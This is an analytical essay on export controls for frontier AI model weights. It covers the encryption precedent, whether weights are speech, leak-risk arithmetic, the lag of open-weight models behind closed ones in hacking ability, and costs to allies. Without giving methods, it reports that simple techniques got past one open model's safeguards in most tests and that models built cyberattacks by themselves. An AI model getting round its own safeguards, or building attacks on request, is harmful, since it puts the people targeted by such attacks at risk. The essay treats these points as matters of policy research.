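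Publishing AI research also gives away less than publishing encryption research did in the 1990s. A good programmer could then turn a paper on encryption into a working program, so knowing the method was almost as useful as having the software. A paper on how to train a leading AI model doesn't provide the weights, and a reader would need a great deal of money and many chips to produce similar ones. Woodward and Rogoyski are right that experts can carry knowledge abroad, but those experts would still need a data centre to train such a model.

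The Cobalt Strike campaign is an encouraging precedent for controlling API access but not for controlling stolen weights. Investigators could find the cracked copies because beacons have to contact a server that is reachable over the internet. Resellers of access to Claude have a similar weakness, since their requests must eventually reach Anthropic. A laboratory that runs stolen weights on its own machines doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't need to contact an outside server.

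Updates helped Fortra too. SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years* notes that cracked copies are usually older versions. Security software gets better at detecting attack tools as they age, which puts some pressure on users of cracked copies to find newer ones. A stolen AI model, by contrast, keeps working without updates, even after newer models outperform it.

### Whether model weights are speech

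The constitutional comparison is the most disputed. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did. Rozenshtein disagrees, at least about weights, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while even an expert can't read billions of weights and understand what they mean. The Bernstein panel ruled only on source code and left open the status of object code, which is closer to weights in being hard for people to read.

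One reply is that weights are scientific data, which can deserve protection even if nobody learns anything from reading the raw numbers. Rozenshtein answers that people distribute weights mainly to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. This seems the stronger argument when a developer sells a finished model, but less so when a researcher publishes weights so that others can study the model.

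An export control on model weights could survive even if courts held that weights were protected speech. In 2000 another federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that encryption source code was protected speech, and that ruling, unlike the Bernstein opinion, was never withdrawn. But in 2001 a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

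Rozenshtein also accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model at all, much as a ban on a video game would. He thinks controls on weights rarely do this, since most people use models through the cloud. By that reasoning, the June 2026 order against Anthropic raised a harder free-speech question than ECCN 4E091 had, because the order cut off use of the models, while ECCN 4E091 controlled weights.

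## What incomplete enforcement can still achieve

Many critics think export controls on AI software are futile. They argue that copies cost almost nothing, that one leak can supply everyone, that too many parties hold the software for all of them to keep it safe, and that the people who take it are usually beyond the reach of enforcement. If they are right, controls burden honest users and only inconvenience those willing to break the rules.

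The argument is convincing if a government wants to keep software away from rivals permanently. But it may only want to delay them for a year, or limit how widely they can use what they take. Whether controls achieve these aims depends on how long the software stays contained and how useful a copy is afterwards.

### Copying is cheap, but wide use is not

A thief can copy a leading model onto a drive, but needs chips to run it. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese company that offered a stolen model to the public would have to take chips away from its own models.

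A hacker needs far less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long attempt at about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. In an experiment listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

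The need for chips therefore makes it much harder to replace an American company's whole service, but only slightly harder to carry out a few damaging attacks. This obstacle also shrinks over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trailed the best models by a year or less.

### What one leak gives away

A leaked copy stays as good as it was on the day it leaked, while other models improve. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that was equally capable by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), was free to download 64 days later. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have gained about two months over someone who waited for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

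A company running a stolen model also goes without the technical support, new versions and enforceable contract that a legitimate customer gets from the developer, and it can't advertise what it is using. These drawbacks would discourage ordinary businesses but matter little to an intelligence service.

Debate over how much harm a single leak can do before the model goes out of date has centred on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks a leak of its weights would have looked more like an acceleration of existing trouble than a new kind of danger. He points out that GLM-5.3, which he considers comparably capable, had been available for over a month with little public sign of harm.

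In late October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it. A few weeks of public reports are weak evidence either way, because the most skilled attackers try not to be noticed. The rise in disclosed flaws may also partly reflect defenders using the same models.

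Some leaks would be much worse than others. Barnett is most concerned about models that could automate AI research, because whoever held one could use it to develop better methods and then better models. The holder would therefore not simply fall behind. A single leak of such a model might be enough to defeat the controls, so a government would have reason to accept much heavier burdens to prevent it.

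### Holders and culprits

The number of organisations that hold a model's weights is partly a policy choice. A developer that serves the world from its own data centres may be the only holder. If it licenses copies to governments, cloud companies and foreign partners, there may soon be dozens. Export controls cannot prevent illicit copying of open-weight models because many parties already hold the weights, but a developer or government can limit how many parties hold a closed model's weights.

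American authorities can rarely punish someone in Beijing, which is a good argument against relying on punishment but a much weaker one against prevention. Most of the organisations that hold closed weights are American companies or their partners, and a government can inspect, fine or refuse to license them. These organisations can limit outgoing data or close suspicious accounts without knowing who is behind an attack.

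### How much leaks shorten a lead

In a hypothetical case, twenty organisations hold a set of weights, and each has a 3 per cent chance of leaking them in any year. The chance that nobody has leaked them is 54 per cent after one year (0.97²⁰) and 30 per cent after two.

Those odds sound hopeless, but a leak does damage only if it comes before rivals have built an equally good model themselves. The protection lasts until a leak or a rival's success, whichever comes first. If rivals need T years, the average protection in years is:

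(1 − 0.544^T) ÷ 0.609

Here 0.544 is the chance of a year without a leak, and 0.609 is minus the natural logarithm of that chance. If T is half a year, the answer is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The table also shows the result if only five organisations hold the weights.

| Time rivals need to match the model | Average protection with 20 holders | Average protection with 5 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 2.9 months |
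| 6 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 12 months | 9.0 months | 11.1 months |
| 36 months | 16.5 months | 28.9 months |

Removing 15 of the 20 holders gains less than three weeks when rivals are six months behind, but more than a year when they are three years behind. Expensive security therefore makes most sense for software that rivals could not soon build themselves.

Slowing rivals down can also add more protection than stopping leaks. With 20 holders and rivals six months behind, preventing every leak would add 0.8 months of protection. Doubling the time rivals need would add 3.8 months, even if the leaks continued.

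The calculation treats leaks as independent, although one flaw in widely used software could expose several holders at once, and it ignores that more valuable models attract more attackers. On the other hand, it counts every leak as a total loss. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so criminals and other countries may get nothing from the theft.

### How far open-weight models trail

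Guarding a closed model no longer keeps its abilities from anyone once people can download an equally good model from abroad. Trade lawyers call this foreign availability. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long protection can last, however good the security is.

Raschka measured the lag by counting back from the day each open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. After release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 on 3 December.

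Tests of hacking ability mostly show a longer lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on a cybersecurity index. This places it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models, as AISI did in Britain. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the most recent result, from tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

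| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
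| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

These figures may understate the lead. Raschka notes that developers often have stronger unreleased models. Open-weight models also seem to do better on tests whose questions are public, perhaps because their developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

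It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI measured a lag in hacking of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and its December result suggests little change since then.

With lags of three to seven months, leaks from 20 holders in the invented example would shorten protection by one to five weeks. Preventing leaks alone therefore adds little protection time for general-purpose models at the current frontier. It could add much more for an unreleased model with a new and dangerous ability, or for military software that took years of secret testing to develop.

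### Kimi K3 and the gap in a single skill

A model that is only slightly behind overall can be much further behind in the skill a government worries about. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability when Moonshot released its weights in July 2026, but UK AISI and CAISI examined its hacking ability that month and found it well behind the best closed models.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

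The gap was smaller on the simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it once.

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. The testers also based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Still, the difference between 0 out of 41 and 20 out of 41 is large, and in July it would have been reasonable to think that keeping the best closed models from attackers protected something important.

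The protection did not last long. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. In December, Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5, one of the two models the US government had ordered Anthropic in June to keep from foreigners.

### What defenders can do with five months

Delay is useful mainly if someone uses the time. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best example so far. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, say that defenders with access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Mythos Preview.

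That was a company's decision, not an export control, and the company itself supplied the figure. But it shows how a temporary lead could bring a lasting benefit, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after attackers get better models.

Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. Delays are dangerous because published fixes can show attackers where the flaws are. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A real attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious web page. Even so, a five-month head start may not make a hospital any safer if the hospital takes six months to install updates.

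When the lead ends, the protection that safeguards provide also ends abruptly. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

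### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

The most direct evidence of delay comes from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, carried by The Business Times. It describes American safeguards against distillation, which limit what Chinese laboratories can copy, and the November American rule on data centres, which limits the chips they can rent.

The anonymous source blamed the safeguards against copying for part of the delay that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 had already faced. The same source said the new chip restrictions could push its release back further, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

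The report on Moonshot concerns only chips. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Moonshot made this worst-case forecast a week after the rule took effect, and it may keep some of that access or find replacements.

Zhipu has already partly adapted. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as others three or four times its size. If so, Zhipu has made up for some of the computing power it lacks.

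A rough calculation shows how long chip limits might delay a laboratory. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A laboratory with a seventh of the leader's computing power, roughly the ratio of China's to America's, would reach the leader's present level in about 21 months at the slowest rate and under six months at the fastest, assuming it learns the new methods at once and gets no more chips. This wide range is one reason why people who agree that chips matter can still disagree about how long a delay the controls cause.

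*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), a commentary on the June order, argues that three years of chip controls backfired, creating no lasting gap and possibly pushing China to build cheaper models and give them away. The gap did narrow, but Chinese companies might have caught up entirely if they had been able to buy as many chips as they wanted. Chatham House is more careful. It accepts that the controls reduced Chinese companies' computing power but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong and much cheaper model.

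There is almost no evidence about the effect of export controls on model software itself. The United States never enforced its control on weights, and its order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. American developers built the safeguards against distillation to protect their own products, and the November rule covers chips. The record so far shows that obstacles can slow Chinese developers, but not that a licence requirement for models would.

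### The cost to defenders and allies

A control that keeps a model from both attackers and defenders wastes the lead it is supposed to protect. If attackers will have an equal model in five months, a 19-day shutdown like the one in June takes up about an eighth of the time defenders have to prepare.

Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the customers in allied countries who lost access in June had no remedy under their contracts. They think the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. Losing access to the best model matters little to a town council that uses default passwords, but it matters a great deal to a team searching a power grid's software for unknown flaws. More organisations will be in that team's position as the models improve.

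Customers who fear another shutdown may choose a supplier whose service the US government can't cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to Zhipu, which released GLM-5.2 within days of the June order and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Japan's Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order could explain the advertising, but the models must have been in development long before it.

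Their figures on market share have the same weakness. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. The order was less than three weeks old when they wrote, so almost all of that growth must have come before it. Price is a likelier explanation. AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the newer Kimi model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The order probably gave foreign customers one more reason to switch to Chinese models, as many were already doing.

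Few allies can replace American models with their own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for leading models, and the cost of staying at the frontier grows two to three and a half times each year. A smaller country can more easily run someone else's open-weight model on its own computers. Amazon released an American option, Ergo, in December, but it is about three months behind the best Chinese model in ability.

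### The cost to foreign researchers

Rules based on nationality also affect the people who build American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite counts showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad and up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals bars most of the laboratories' engineers from their best models.

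The June order exempted American citizens and permanent residents, and many people who were born or trained abroad have since become one or the other. The share it excluded must therefore have been smaller than 70 per cent, though nobody has published the number. Losing even a tenth of a research team would be serious if that tenth included the people who understood the safeguards best. A researcher who might lose access overnight also has a reason to take a job in London or Toronto, taking knowledge that no licence for weights would cover. The January 2025 rule exempted regular employees, which would have avoided most of these problems.

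### Who should face the controls

Among critics of broad controls, Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model as strong as Mythos could help hostile hackers if its safeguards failed, but they would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They cite China, where more than 700 models had completed a required government filing by the end of 2025 and the industry still grew quickly. Domestic testing also protects against American criminals and doesn't require anyone to check users' nationality. But it can't make a foreign developer add safeguards to a model like GLM-5.3.

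Fedasiuk would punish Chinese laboratories for large-scale fraud, such as using thousands of false accounts, but not for distillation itself. He doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on distillation, and thinks an effective one would protect two or three leading companies and harm every other developer. He expects action against the fraud to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot have made important advances of their own. In the invented example, slowing rivals was worth more than preventing leaks, so slowing them is a more useful goal than it may sound.

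Chatham House expects people to get around any single control, so it recommends using several at once. Governments would limit the computing power available for training, restrict who can send requests to a model and how many they can send, and check the identity of people who use leading systems through cloud companies. If a rival had a 50% chance of getting past each of three independent controls, it would get past all of them one time in eight. Real controls are not fully independent, however. A good false identity might defeat both the limits on requests and the cloud companies' checks, and someone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can ignore both.

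Allied governments would also need to enforce the layers, and Chatham House thinks Washington's policy changes give allies reason to avoid depending on American systems. A government that wants their help with enforcement may have to promise them something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski propose negotiated guarantees of access. A guarantee could cover named defenders, such as a national cybersecurity agency or an electricity company, much as the Commerce Department approved a list of partners for Mythos in June. The defenders would use the model through an API, so more organizations could use it without holding the weights.
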